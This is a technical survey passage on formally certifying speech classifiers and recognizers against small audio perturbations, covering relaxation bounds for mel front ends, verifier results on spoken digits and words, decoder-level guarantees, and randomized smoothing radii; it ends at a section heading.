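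The midpoint tangent can be negative, so it can fail at the next step, where the logarithm is undefined for negative numbers. If x lies between 1 and 5, the tangent is 6x − 9, which equals −3 at x = 1. A verifier using this line would have to allow a negative energy, although a square is never negative. For positive x, the tangent takes negative values whenever u is more than three times ℓ.

PROVER then moves the point of contact toward zero until the line's lowest value over the range is 0.00001. In the example, the new line is almost exactly 4x − 4. It is sound and stays positive, but at x = 5 it gives 16, compared with 21 for the old tangent and 25 for the true square.

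Even this line can be very loose after the logarithm. If a mel filter covered only this one frequency, the line would give a lower bound of 0.00001 on its energy. The logarithm of that bound is about −11.5, while the true minimum is log 1 = 0. Most filters cover several frequencies, so other energies usually keep the sum further from zero. If the range of x includes zero, PROVER's lower line is zero. A filter that covered only such frequencies would then have a lower bound of zero, and its logarithm would have no finite lower bound. Many front ends avoid this by adding a small constant before the logarithm.

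The logarithm is concave, so here the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper one. For a filter output x between ℓ and u, PROVER uses

log ℓ + (x − ℓ)·log(u/ℓ)/(u − ℓ) ≤ log x ≤ 2x/(u + ℓ) − 1 + log((u + ℓ)/2)

Ryou and colleagues describe the upper line as parallel to the chord, but their formula gives the tangent at the midpoint, which has a different slope. The formula is the sound version, because a line through that point parallel to the chord would cross the curve.

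The logarithm also makes quiet parts of a recording much more sensitive to small changes than loud ones. If an attacker can shift a Fourier value by 0.05 either way, the logarithm of its square varies by 0.02 when the value is 10 and by 2.2 when it is 0.1. An attacker with the same limit on changes to every sample therefore has the most influence over the features in near-silent frames and weak frequency bands.

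### How PROVER measures loudness

Ryou and colleagues measure a perturbation by comparing its largest sample with the largest sample in the recording:

level in decibels = 20 · log₁₀( max |δᵢ| / max |sᵢ| )

The perturbation level in decibels sets an ℓ∞ budget relative to the peak of each recording. Quieter perturbations have more negative levels, and every 20 decibels changes the budget by a factor of ten. At −80 dB, the attacker can change each sample by up to one ten-thousandth of the peak.

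Most digital speech uses 16-bit samples, which are whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The last column below shows how far the attacker could move a sample if the recording's peak were as high as the format allows.

| Level | Largest change, as a fraction of the peak | Largest change, in 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|
| −70 dB | 1/3,162 | 10.4 |
| −80 dB | 1/10,000 | 3.3 |
| −90 dB | 1/31,623 | 1.04 |
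| −100 dB | 1/100,000 | 0.33 |
| −110 dB | 1/316,228 | 0.10 |

At −100 dB, the attacker cannot change any sample by one 16-bit step, so the only 16-bit file within the budget is the original. For a recording whose peak is a tenth of the maximum, the same is true at −80 dB. A certificate at these levels covers only changes to audio that reaches the network without being rounded to 16 bits.

### Spoken digits and single words

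Ryou and colleagues first tested a network that recognizes spoken digits, recorded by six speakers at 8,000 samples per second. The front end takes a 256-sample frame every 200 samples and computes ten mel features for each frame. The recordings average 14.7 frames, or a little under 0.4 seconds. The network has a layer of 40 ReLUs followed by two LSTM layers of 32 units, and it classifies 83.6% of recordings correctly. At each level from −90 to −70 dB, they tried to certify the first 100 correctly classified recordings.

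PROVER certified 86% of these recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB when it bounded each gate product with one plane above and one below. At −70 dB, it certified twice as many recordings with learned combinations of planes as with single planes.

Much of this success depends on the front-end relaxations. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the linear bounds on the square and the logarithm with intervals, the certified share fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. Intervals lose the connections among the Fourier values in a frame, which all depend on the same 256 samples, and between neighboring frames, which share 56 samples.

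The second network recognizes 35 words from Google Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings. Ryou and colleagues reduced the sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second and used frames of 1,024 samples, so eight frames without overlap would cover a whole recording. The network has 50 ReLUs and two LSTM layers of 50 units, and its accuracy is 80%. With learned combinations of planes, PROVER certified 75% of correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. If the 100 tested recordings are typical, the 46% certified at −100 dB amounts to about 37% of all recordings, including those the network gets wrong. Verification takes longer than for digits, partly because each recording has 34 margins to prove instead of nine.

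Lin and colleagues later tested DeepPrism on the same two collections, again with proofs that covered the square and the logarithm. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified recordings each method certified. The last two columns give results for learned combinations, with planes fitted to four triangles or 16 rectangles.

| Task | Level | RNN-Guard | PROVER, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, 4 triangles | DeepPrism, 16 rectangles |
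|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −90 dB | 27 | 86 | 88 | 89 | 91 |
| Digits | −85 dB | 11 | 81 | 84 | 86 | 89 |
| Digits | −80 dB | 0 | 70 | 72 | 78 | 85 |
| 35 words | −100 dB | 20 | 44 | 46 | 52 | 67 |
| 35 words | −95 dB | 6 | 28 | 29 | 44 | 52 |
| 35 words | −90 dB | 0 | 14 | 14 | 27 | 30 |
| 35 words | −80 dB | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

With single planes, DeepPrism certified at most three more recordings than PROVER, a much smaller lead than on images of handwritten digits. Dividing the range of each product more finely helped more, raising the number of spoken digits certified at −80 dB from 72 to 85. Loose gate bounds therefore caused at least some of the failures. Finer division did not always help, evidently because the search for the best combination of planes does not always find it. For words at −90 dB, the version with two rectangles certified 35 recordings, five more than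 the version with 16.

The learned combinations are also slow. At −80 dB, DeepPrism took about 21 seconds per digit with single planes, 137 seconds with four triangles and 292 seconds with 16 rectangles. With 16 rectangles, it took 682 seconds for a one-second word.

Neither group describes using adversarial or certified training for its speech networks. Ryou and colleagues used standard training for the image network in their comparison with POPQORN, so they probably used it for their speech networks too. Training on the bound greatly increased the number of certificates for recurrent text classifiers, and it might do the same for speech.

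Speech also gets little attention in the field's main verification competition. The 2026 competition had 30 scored benchmarks, and none of those that Ladner and colleagues describe is a speech task. Another, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, may involve audio, but its description was not yet available.

### Certified perturbations and real attacks

Ryou and colleagues take their threat model from Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system. They report that the attack succeeded every time. If we take −30 dB as a rough size for the perturbations in such attacks, each sample can change by about 3% of the peak. That is 316 times the change allowed at −80 dB, where DeepPrism certified 85 of 100 digits, and 3,162 times the change allowed at −100 dB, where it certified 67 of 100 words.

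Comparisons like this require decibel values that are defined the same way. The signal-to-noise ratio that Olivier and Raj use depends on average energy rather than the peak, and its sign is reversed.

Converting between the two measures requires knowing the ratio of the recording's peak to its root-mean-square amplitude. If that ratio is ten, a perturbation that changes every sample by the full −80 dB budget has a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 decibels. The attack on DeepSpeech2 that Olivier and Raj report had a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, so its noise was 33 decibels louder, or about 45 times larger in amplitude. Comparing 80 directly with 27 would overstate the difference as 53 decibels, or a factor of about 450.

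By either measure, the certified perturbations are much smaller than those in the attacks, but this does not show that the digit and word classifiers are vulnerable to perturbations of intermediate size. The attacks made much larger systems output a whole sentence of the attacker's choosing, which may require a larger change than making a small classifier confuse two words. Neither verification paper compares the share of inputs it certifies with the results of an attack on the same speech networks, so it is unclear how many of the remaining inputs lack a certificate only because the bounds are loose.

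### Certificates that start after the front end

Some researchers avoid the square and the logarithm by letting the attacker change the features instead of the waveform. According to *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), preprocessing can change which input space a certificate covers. The paper studies certificates obtained by adding noise, but this point also applies to relaxations.

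*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) uses star sets for this kind of certificate. A star set contains every point that equals a center plus multiples of several fixed vectors, where the multipliers satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It is like a zonotope, except that the limits on one multiplier can depend on the others.

They tested three networks. One LSTM distinguished white, pink and brown noise from two features, the centroid and slope of the mel spectrum. The other two networks, an LSTM and an LSTM with convolutional layers, classified recordings of nine men pronouncing two Japanese vowels, with 12 features per time step and 7 to 29 steps. (The paper calls the nine classes vowels, but with two vowels and nine speakers, the classes must be the speakers.)

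The perturbations ranged from 50% to 90% of the mean feature value. These are the reported shares of robust recordings when the attacker could change every feature at every time step:

| Network | Perturbation of 50% | Perturbation of 70% | Perturbation of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise type, LSTM | 80.33% | 25.67% | 8.33% |
| Japanese vowels, LSTM | 74.86% | 27.17% | 8.38% |
| Japanese vowels, convolutional LSTM | 65.89% | 18.78% | 0% |

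According to the method, the LSTM for Japanese vowels was robust on every recording if the attacker could change only one time step, even with perturbations of 90%.

These figures look far better than the waveform results, but the method behind them has an error. To handle the LSTM's gates, Pal and Johnson assume that multiplying two star sets entry by entry gives another star set, which is false in general. Suppose two star sets each consist of the points (t, 1 − t) for t between 0 and 1. Their products include (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so they do not form a star set with linear constraints, which must be convex. A slightly larger star set could still give a sound bound, but their formula does not produce one, because its center has n entries and its vectors have 2n.

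One of the results also looks inconsistent. At 50%, the LSTM for Japanese vowels was robust on 74.86% of recordings when every feature could change, but on 68.21% when only the first feature could. An attacker who can change every feature can choose to change only the first, so the 74.86% should not be the higher figure unless the two tests used different perturbation sizes. These percentages therefore should not count as proofs.

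Certificates on features are more common for systems that use a large pretrained encoder. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) trains a small two-layer classifier to identify the spoken language from the encoder's output. "Convex" in the title refers to the training problem, which has no separate local minima, and the method does not relax a perturbed set. The trained weights bound how fast the classifier's output can change, which gives a certified radius r_h around each feature vector.

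To convert this into a radius for the audio, one divides by the encoder's Lipschitz bound L_E:

r_x = r_h / L_E

If the best available bound for the encoder is 1,000, a radius of 1 in feature space guarantees a radius of only 0.001 in the audio. According to the paper, these bounds can be highly pessimistic for deep Transformer encoders, so it uses the feature-space certificates as its main measure of stability.

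### Filters and volume changes

A different microphone or room can change a recording by far more than any certified budget while leaving the words easy to understand. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) let an attacker multiply each mel band of a spectrogram by a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The number stays the same throughout the recording, much as a room's resonance would.

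This attacker controls only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the network. Dettmer and colleagues adapted PGD to this attack by summing each band's gradients over time. They attacked a Transformer and a convolutional network on three tasks, including classifying the 35 words in Google Speech Commands, and both networks lost much of their accuracy, even with small ε. Adversarial training made the Transformer more robust, but it slightly reduced accuracy on unmodified recordings and made training take up to ten times as long.

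An ℓ∞ budget on the waveform is poorly suited to such changes. If ε is 0.1, a filter can change a sound within one band by at least 5% of its amplitude, hundreds of times the −80 dB budget. Dettmer and colleagues suggest using verification tools to obtain guarantees against filters, and note that other researchers have already done this for frequency-based changes to images.

Relaxation may be better suited to filters than to arbitrary noise. Multiplying a mel energy by h adds log h to its logarithm. If the filter acts just before the logarithm, a verifier can treat each log h as an unknown with a known range, and the front end needs no relaxation. The verifier would have 64 or 128 unknowns instead of one for each of thousands of samples. The bounds would still loosen inside the network, and for large ε the ranges would be wide.

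A volume change is simpler still, because the verifier has only one unknown for the whole recording. Changing the volume by β decibels multiplies every sample by 10^(β/20), which adds about 0.23β to every log-mel feature. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certified one-second spoken commands against such changes using random volume changes instead of a relaxation. Of 100 commands, the underlying network classified 93 correctly, and the method certified 89 for changes of up to 2 decibels and 69 for up to 4, ignoring rounding errors in the stored audio. A 4-decibel increase raises every sample by 58%, which at the peak is 5,800 times the −80 dB budget.

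## What would a guarantee for a whole transcription require?

A guarantee for a transcription has to rule out every other text, and there are too many to check one by one. With a simple decoder, the guarantee can be split into thousands of margins like those of a classifier. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a convex-relaxation certificate for a complete speech recognizer. The closest precedent covers networks that read words in photographs, which are less than one-fiftieth the size of the smallest version of Whisper.

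### The property to prove

Let F be the network that turns a recording x into scores, and D the decoder that turns the scores into text. The simplest guarantee is that the text never changes:

D(F(x + δ)) = D(F(x)) for every allowed δ

A digit classifier has ten possible outputs, so a proof needs nine margins, one for each wrong digit. Ten seconds of speech comes to roughly 150 characters, and with 26 letters, a space and an apostrophe there are more than 10²¹⁷ texts of that length. That is too many to compute a margin for each, so a practical proof has to work with the separate decisions the decoder uses to build the text.

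A transcription that is guaranteed not to change may still contain mistakes. Certified accuracy for classifiers counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly. Applied to whole transcriptions, the same rule would exclude many recordings even without an attack. Mistakes are usually measured by the word error rate (WER), the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the number of words in the correct text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) reports an average WER of 5.42% for the most accurate of 86 systems on short English recordings. If errors occurred independently at that rate, only about a quarter of 25-word sentences would have none. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share of error-free sentences is probably higher.

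### Greedy CTC decoding

A greedy CTC decoder takes the highest-scoring label in each frame, merges repeats and deletes blanks. If no allowed perturbation changes the top label in any frame, the text cannot change either. Write lₜ for the top label of frame t on the clean recording. It is then enough to prove

Fₜ,ₗ(x + δ) − Fₜ,ₖ(x + δ) > 0, with l = lₜ

for every frame t, every other label k and every allowed δ. Each of these is an ordinary margin between two of the network's outputs, so Wong and Kolter's method applies without change.

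Suppose the network produces 50 frames per second and chooses among 29 symbols (28 characters and the blank). A ten-second recording has 500 frames, and in each one the chosen symbol must be compared with 28 others, which gives 500 × 28 = 14,000 margins. All of them can share the same bounds on the hidden neurons. Computing those bounds exactly takes at least 160,000 passes for this recording, so the margins do not account for most of the computation.

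The greater difficulty is that every frame has to be certified. If each frame had a 99.9% chance of certification, independently of the others, the chance of certifying all 500 would be only 61%. At 99% per frame, it would be 0.7%.

### Label changes that leave the text alone

Certifying every frame is sufficient but not necessary, because different label sequences can collapse to the same text. For example, "c-a" (where "-" is the blank), "cca" and "caa" all collapse to "ca". Frames at the edge of a sound are likely to have nearly tied scores, so they will often fail certification even when the text would not change.

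The verifier cannot ignore such frames, because individually harmless changes can together alter the transcription. In "cc-aa-t", either "a" can turn into a blank without affecting the word "cat". If both do, the text becomes "ct".

STR-Cert, a method by Shao and colleagues for text in images, lists for each frame every label that the verifier cannot rule out. It then checks whether all combinations of these labels collapse to the original text. The check can stop early if any frame has more than three possible labels, because at least one of them differs from the clean labels of that frame and both its neighbors, and substituting it changes the text.

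Three possible labels in each of 500 frames would give more than 10²³⁸ combinations, but a program can check them all without trying each one separately. It reads the frames in order and records only how much of the text is complete and whether the last label was a blank. A text of 150 characters has 301 such states, so the check takes fewer than half a million steps. The result is conservative because some combinations may require different perturbations in different frames.

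### Decoders that write one token at a time

An attention decoder, such as Whisper's, bases each token (a word or part of a word) partly on the tokens it has already produced. A wrong token could therefore affect everything after it, so a guarantee for the whole transcription seems to require bounds on the decoder's behavior after every possible mistake.

For greedy decoding, a proof by induction can cover the whole transcription without considering wrong prefixes. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the clean transcription, including the token that marks its end. For each k, the verifier proves that yₖ remains the top choice under every allowed perturbation, given the clean prefix y₁, …, yₖ₋₁. The first token has no prefix, so its certificate applies directly. If the first k − 1 tokens are unchanged, the decoder receives the clean prefix, so the certificate for yₖ applies too. The whole transcription is therefore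 unchanged.

With 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this requires bounds on about two million margins. A looser test needs only one bound per token. If the cross-entropy loss for the correct token stays below log 2 (about 0.69), that token's probability stays above one half, so no other token can be more probable. The loss fusion technique of Xu and colleagues, which treats the loss as the network's output, can compute this bound.

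The same induction works for a greedy transducer if the verifier also certifies each decision to write nothing and move on to the next frame. Many transducers track the text so far with a small recurrent network. The induction fixes the prefix that network receives, so its output is constant and needs no relaxation.

### Beam search and language models

Many recognizers use beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and chooses the one with the best total score. Proofs about the top label in each frame, or the top token at each step, are then not enough to guarantee the transcription.

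With beam search, an attack can change a CTC network's transcription without changing the top label in any frame. For example, a network might have two frames and two labels, "a" and blank, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 in both frames. Greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing. A beam search that adds up the probabilities of all label sequences with the same text gives the empty text 0.36 and "a" 0.64, so it outputs "a". If an attacker raises the blank's probability to 0.75 in both frames, blank is still the top label in each, but the probability of the empty text rises to 0.56 and the beam search outputs nothing.

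A language model adds a score for how plausible each text is as language. An attacker cannot change this score for a given text, because the language model does not receive the audio. But the added scores can make a text rank first even if it does not have the top token at every step. A small change in the audio scores can then reverse the ranking of two texts while every top token stays the same.

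One could repair the induction by proving that the search keeps the same candidates at every step and ranks the same one first at the end. With five candidates and 50,000 tokens, each step ranks 250,000 continuations. The fifth and sixth are likely to have close scores, so the proof would often fail because of a candidate that has no effect on the final text. A recognizer built for certification would do better to use greedy decoding, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate.

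### Weaker guarantees

Instead of requiring identical text, one could set a tolerance τ:

WER(D(F(x + δ)), correct text) ≤ τ for every allowed δ

With greedy CTC decoding, frame certificates can sometimes bound the word error rate (WER) of a whole transcription. Suppose the verifier certifies every frame of a 25-word sentence except a few inside two of the words, and shows that none of those few can become a space. Each of the two words may change or disappear, which adds at most one edit per word. If the clean transcription already has one error, the WER cannot exceed 3/25, or 12%. If an uncertified frame could become a space, it could split a word in two and add another edit.

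A tolerance is much harder to prove for a decoder that outputs one token at a time. After the first token that the verifier cannot certify, the prefix may differ from the clean one, so none of the later certificates apply and the rest of the output could in principle be anything.

Even a low WER can hide a serious change. Replacing "do" with "don't" in a 25-word sentence gives a WER of only 4%.

It may be easier to guarantee that the output is not a particular sentence. In Olivier and Raj's example, an attacker wants the output to be "OK Google, browse to evil.com". If a verifier certifies that one frame of a greedy CTC model keeps the label "z", the output must contain a "z", so it cannot be that command. This requires certifying 28 margins instead of 14,000. For a token-by-token decoder, certifying the first token rules out every command that starts with a different one. Such a proof could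 protect against a fixed list of dangerous commands, though the attacker could still cause other errors.

### Certified reading of text in images

Shao and colleagues apply linear bound propagation to three kinds of network that read a word from a photograph. Two straighten the text, extract features with convolutional layers and pass the features to an LSTM. One of these uses a CTC decoder, and the other uses an attention decoder with a second LSTM. The third network is a vision transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel.

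These networks are small, with 500,000 to 700,000 parameters. The images have 20 × 100 gray pixels, and the networks assign one of 42 symbols to each of 11 to 21 output frames. A proof therefore needs at most 21 × 41 = 861 margins, about a sixteenth of the number needed for ten seconds of speech.

For each of six datasets, Shao and colleagues tried to certify the first 200 images that each network read correctly. The attacker could change every pixel by up to ε. The table gives the share of these images that were certified, averaged across the datasets.

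| Network | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CTC decoder | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% | 49 |
| LSTM with attention decoder | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% | 92 |
| Vision transformer | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 14 |

These results show that bound propagation can certify a whole sequence of characters, including the output of a CTC decoder, but the perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.003 is less than one step on the usual 255-step scale.

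Some label changes in the CTC network leave the text unchanged, so its low-confidence frames often do not matter. Among images that the networks read with reasonable confidence, the CTC network had the highest certified share of the three.

Longer words were harder to certify. For both LSTM networks, the share certified fell markedly once the text was longer than nine characters, and the attention decoder did poorly at eleven or more. Shao and colleagues attribute this to looseness that builds up as the LSTM processes the text. In the CTC network, the number of labels that the verifier could not rule out usually rose sharply from one frame to the next. The transformer's share fell less, because its computation does not get deeper as words get longer. But a ten-second transcription is more than ten times as long as the words that were hard to certify here.

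Deeper networks were also harder to certify. Adding a fifth transformer block made almost no difference, but adding a sixth lowered the certified share at ε = 0.005 by 6.5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Shao and colleagues could not feasibly certify networks with additional LSTM layers.

All three networks were trained adversarially rather than on the bound. The transformer's layer normalization does not divide by the standard deviation.

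### What current speech recognizers look like

Srivastav and colleagues list the designs of the open models on their leaderboard as of March 2026. The list has 78 entries, with hybrid models counted twice. "Self-supervised" encoders, such as wav2vec 2.0, are Transformers that first learn from audio without transcriptions.

| Decoder | Conformer-based encoder | Whisper encoder | Self-supervised encoder | Custom encoder | All encoders |
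|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 | 18 | 1 | 7 | 32 |
| CTC | 9 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 26 |
| Large language model | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Transducer | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All decoders | 28 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 78 |

At least 68 of the 78 entries therefore have an encoder built around attention. Recurrence is no longer the typical obstacle, and the objection that Olivier and Raj raised in 2021 now applies to few leading systems. Where recurrence remains, it is mostly in the part of a transducer that tracks the text, where the induction makes it harmless. However, the attention layers that replaced recurrence use products and softmax functions, which are also difficult to bound tightly.

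Six of the ten most accurate systems on short English recordings pass the encoder's output to a large language model. CTC models are more promising for certification because they have no separate text-generating network for the verifier to bound. The most accurate CTC model, NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC, has an average WER of 7.40%, two percentage points above that of the most accurate system overall.

### Size and what verifiers can handle

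Current recognizers are much larger than the networks that verifiers usually handle. According to *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025), Whisper's versions range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, with 4 to 32 blocks in the encoder and as many in the decoder. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), the Parakeet models have 0.6 or 1.1 billion parameters. The table compares some of these recognizers with networks used to test verifiers. For the recognizers, the last column assumes ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second.

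| Network | Parameters | Input values the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Shao and colleagues' vision transformer | About 700,000 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers in the 2026 competition | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Smallest Whisper | 39 million | 160,000 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 1.1 billion | 160,000 |
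| Voxtral Small, a speech language model | 24 billion | 160,000 |

Ladner and colleagues report that the winning verifier proved 127 of 200 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers and found counterexamples to another 33. The competition's vision transformers are deliberately small, with fewer layers and attention heads, because transformers are difficult to verify. They also use batch normalization instead of layer normalization.

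Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The competition also includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, and the winning verifier settled 20 of the 21 properties about them. But only five input numbers can vary, so a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces, which is infeasible with 160,000 audio samples. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, roughly the number of parameters in Parakeet CTC. But that network has a single hidden layer, and they measured memory use without trying to prove anything.

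Depth, attention and the number of inputs are therefore more serious obstacles than the number of weights. Liu and colleagues say their bounds for transformers could apply to continuous inputs such as audio, but they describe transformer verification as underexplored and warn that an earlier method's bounds on attention scores may be too loose for real-world models.

The smallest Whisper would be a natural next test. Its encoder has about 8 million parameters and only four blocks, one fewer than Shao and colleagues' main transformer. The 2026 competition may already have included a similar model. The name of one benchmark, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, suggests that it uses a version of Smart Turn, a model that judges whether a speaker has finished talking. According to *TamilEOT* (2026), Smart Turn v3 consists of a Whisper encoder, which receives eight seconds of audio, and a two-output classifier.

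The benchmark has one network and 50 properties. The winning verifier earned the top score on it, so it presumably proved or disproved at least one property. If the network does contain a Whisper encoder, this would be the closest relaxation-based verification has come to a current speech recognizer. A ten-second transcription would still involve thousands of margins, compared with one for deciding whether someone has stopped speaking.

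## Do randomized smoothing and adversarial training suit speech recognition better?

Randomized smoothing and adversarial training work with almost any network, so Olivier and Raj's objection to relaxation applies to neither. Both have made speech systems much harder to attack. But adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, and smoothing guarantees it in speech only for perturbations about as small as those that relaxation covers.

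### A guarantee from counting votes

Smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new one that works by majority vote. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise is usually Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every input value. Suppose f gives the winning label with probability p on a random noisy copy, and p is above one half. The voting classifier then keeps that label under every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

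R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The formula comes from the worst case for the winning label. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. For a given p, the winning label loses votes fastest if a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement separates it from all other labels. When 90% of the cloud is on the winning side, that boundary is 1.28σ from the center. Moving the cloud 1.28σ toward the boundary puts half of it on each side, so any shorter move leaves the winning label unchanged.

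The calculation uses only σ and p. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this property "model-agnostic", because smoothing applies to any classifier without modification. It doesn't require deriving bounds for softmax or LSTM gates, and no looseness builds up from frame to frame. However, the guarantee covers only the voting classifier, not a single run of f.

### What smoothing costs

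*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, lists smoothing's heavy computation and probabilistic guarantees as drawbacks. Both arise because a program has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit.

According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard procedure uses up to 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph from the large ImageNet collection. Certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes of GPU time per image. A longer input makes each run slower but does not require more runs, whereas exact relaxation bounds need at least 160,000 passes for ten seconds of audio.

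The lower limit on p has a small probability of being wrong, often set at 0.001. This limit also caps the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower limit is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the cap rises to 3.8σ, and reaching 6.4σ would take about 90 billion copies. In practice, a much larger radius requires louder noise, which makes the network less accurate.

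### Noise, enhancement and a vote on each word

Olivier and Raj add Gaussian noise to the waveform, which disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen changes. They then apply speech enhancement to filter out some of the noise. They transcribe several noisy copies and combine the results with ROVER, an older method for merging the outputs of different recognizers.

ROVER aligns the transcriptions and chooses the word at each position by vote. Suppose three noisy copies are transcribed as "turn of the light", "turn off a light" and "turn off the lights". Each transcription has one mistake, but the vote gives "turn off the light".

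These steps are necessary because noise alone makes transcription much less accurate. Even without an attack, DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate (WER) of 63% under noise with σ = 0.02. With the defense, the WER at the same noise level was 12%.

The defense also made attacks much harder. An attacker needed a perturbation with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels to make the undefended DeepSpeech2 transcribe a chosen sentence. With the defense, the ratio fell to 8 decibels, so the noise had to be about nine times larger in amplitude. At 8 decibels, the perturbation has 40% of the ℓ2 length of the recording, so a listener would easily hear it.

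### Why this is not a certificate

The 8-decibel figure comes from particular attacks, and a better attack might need less. Olivier and Raj also state the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) for transcriptions, but say the radius is very hard to compute in practice. Later papers sometimes confuse measured robustness with certified robustness. For example, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, credit the 2021 defense with certifying transcriptions.

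One difficulty is that p must be the probability of the entire text. Suppose noise leaves each word of a 25-word sentence unchanged with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The whole sentence then comes out the same on 60% of noisy copies, which gives a small radius. At 0.97 per word, the figure drops to 47%, which is too low for a certificate.

ROVER's output can also have a very low p. In the example above, the winning text matched none of the three transcriptions, so its p could be close to zero. One could smooth the whole procedure, including the vote, by treating it as the function f. But then each of 10,000 samples would require several runs of the recognizer, and the speech would carry two layers of noise.

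### The radius for ten seconds of speech

Suppose we could compute p, and the same transcription won on 90% of noisy copies at σ = 0.02. The radius would be

R = 0.02 × 1.28 ≈ 0.026

This is the attacker's budget for the whole recording, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. Ten seconds of audio has 160,000 samples, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by 0.026/√160,000, or about 0.000064. That is −84 decibels relative to full scale, or two steps in a 16-bit file. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p.

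| Copies with the same transcription | Radius R | Change per sample, relative to full scale | Change in 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.005 | −98 dB | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.026 | −84 dB | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.047 | −79 dB | 3.8 |
| 99.93% (the cap with 10,000 copies) | 0.064 | −76 dB | 5.2 |

These budgets are similar to the −80 to −100 dB at which relaxation has certified spoken digits and words, although those levels are relative to each recording's peak. The two kinds of guarantee also cover different sounds. An attacker can use an entire ℓ2 budget of 0.026 to move one sample by 840 steps, which makes a click, but an ℓ∞ budget of two steps doesn't allow such a change.

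The smoothing noise is far louder than the perturbations it protects against. Over ten seconds, noise with σ = 0.02 has an ℓ2 length of about 8, more than 300 times the radius for p = 0.9. This ratio is √d/Φ⁻¹(p) for d samples, so making a recording four times as long doubles it.

The gap between proof and experiment is equally large. A ten-second recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 5% of full scale has an ℓ2 length of 20. An 8-decibel attack on it has a length of about 8, again some 300 times the radius. So smoothing may well protect a recognizer against much larger perturbations than the formula can be used to prove.

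### Certificates for speakers and for words

Smoothing is easier to apply to speech tasks with a fixed list of answers. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify several models that identify who is speaking. The paper tests ordinary classification and few-shot recognition, in which the system knows each speaker only from a few recordings. A few-shot system turns each recording into a vector and picks the known speaker whose vector is nearest. Averaging the vectors of many noisy copies of a recording limits how far an attacker's change of a given size can move the average.

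A transcription can also be broken into yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contains the word "off". If "off" appears in 99% of the noisy transcriptions at σ = 0.02, no perturbation shorter than 0.047 can push its probability below one half, even if the rest of the sentence varies from copy to copy.

Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *What Was That Again?*, apply a similar idea to speech recognition. Their method tests whether a word belongs in the transcription and whether it can exclude wrong alternatives. A tournament between candidate texts then selects the final transcription. The method lowered the WER by up to a relative 55% across four recognizers with different architectures. It also issues certificates for words and sentences. They call the mechanism "certification-inspired" and emphasize gains in accuracy and in spotting unreliable transcriptions.

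The word test accumulates "statistical wealth", a term from a branch of statistics that treats evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each noisy copy, at even odds, that the word will appear. If the word's probability were one half or less, the chance of ever reaching $1,000 would be at most one in 1,000, whatever the betting strategy. Reaching $1,000 is therefore strong evidence that the probability is above one half. A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches $1,000 after the word appears ten times in a row.

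Such a test can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, which saves many runs. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026) used the same kind of test to certify image classifiers with one-twentieth of the usual number of noisy copies.

### Noise on the waveform or on the features

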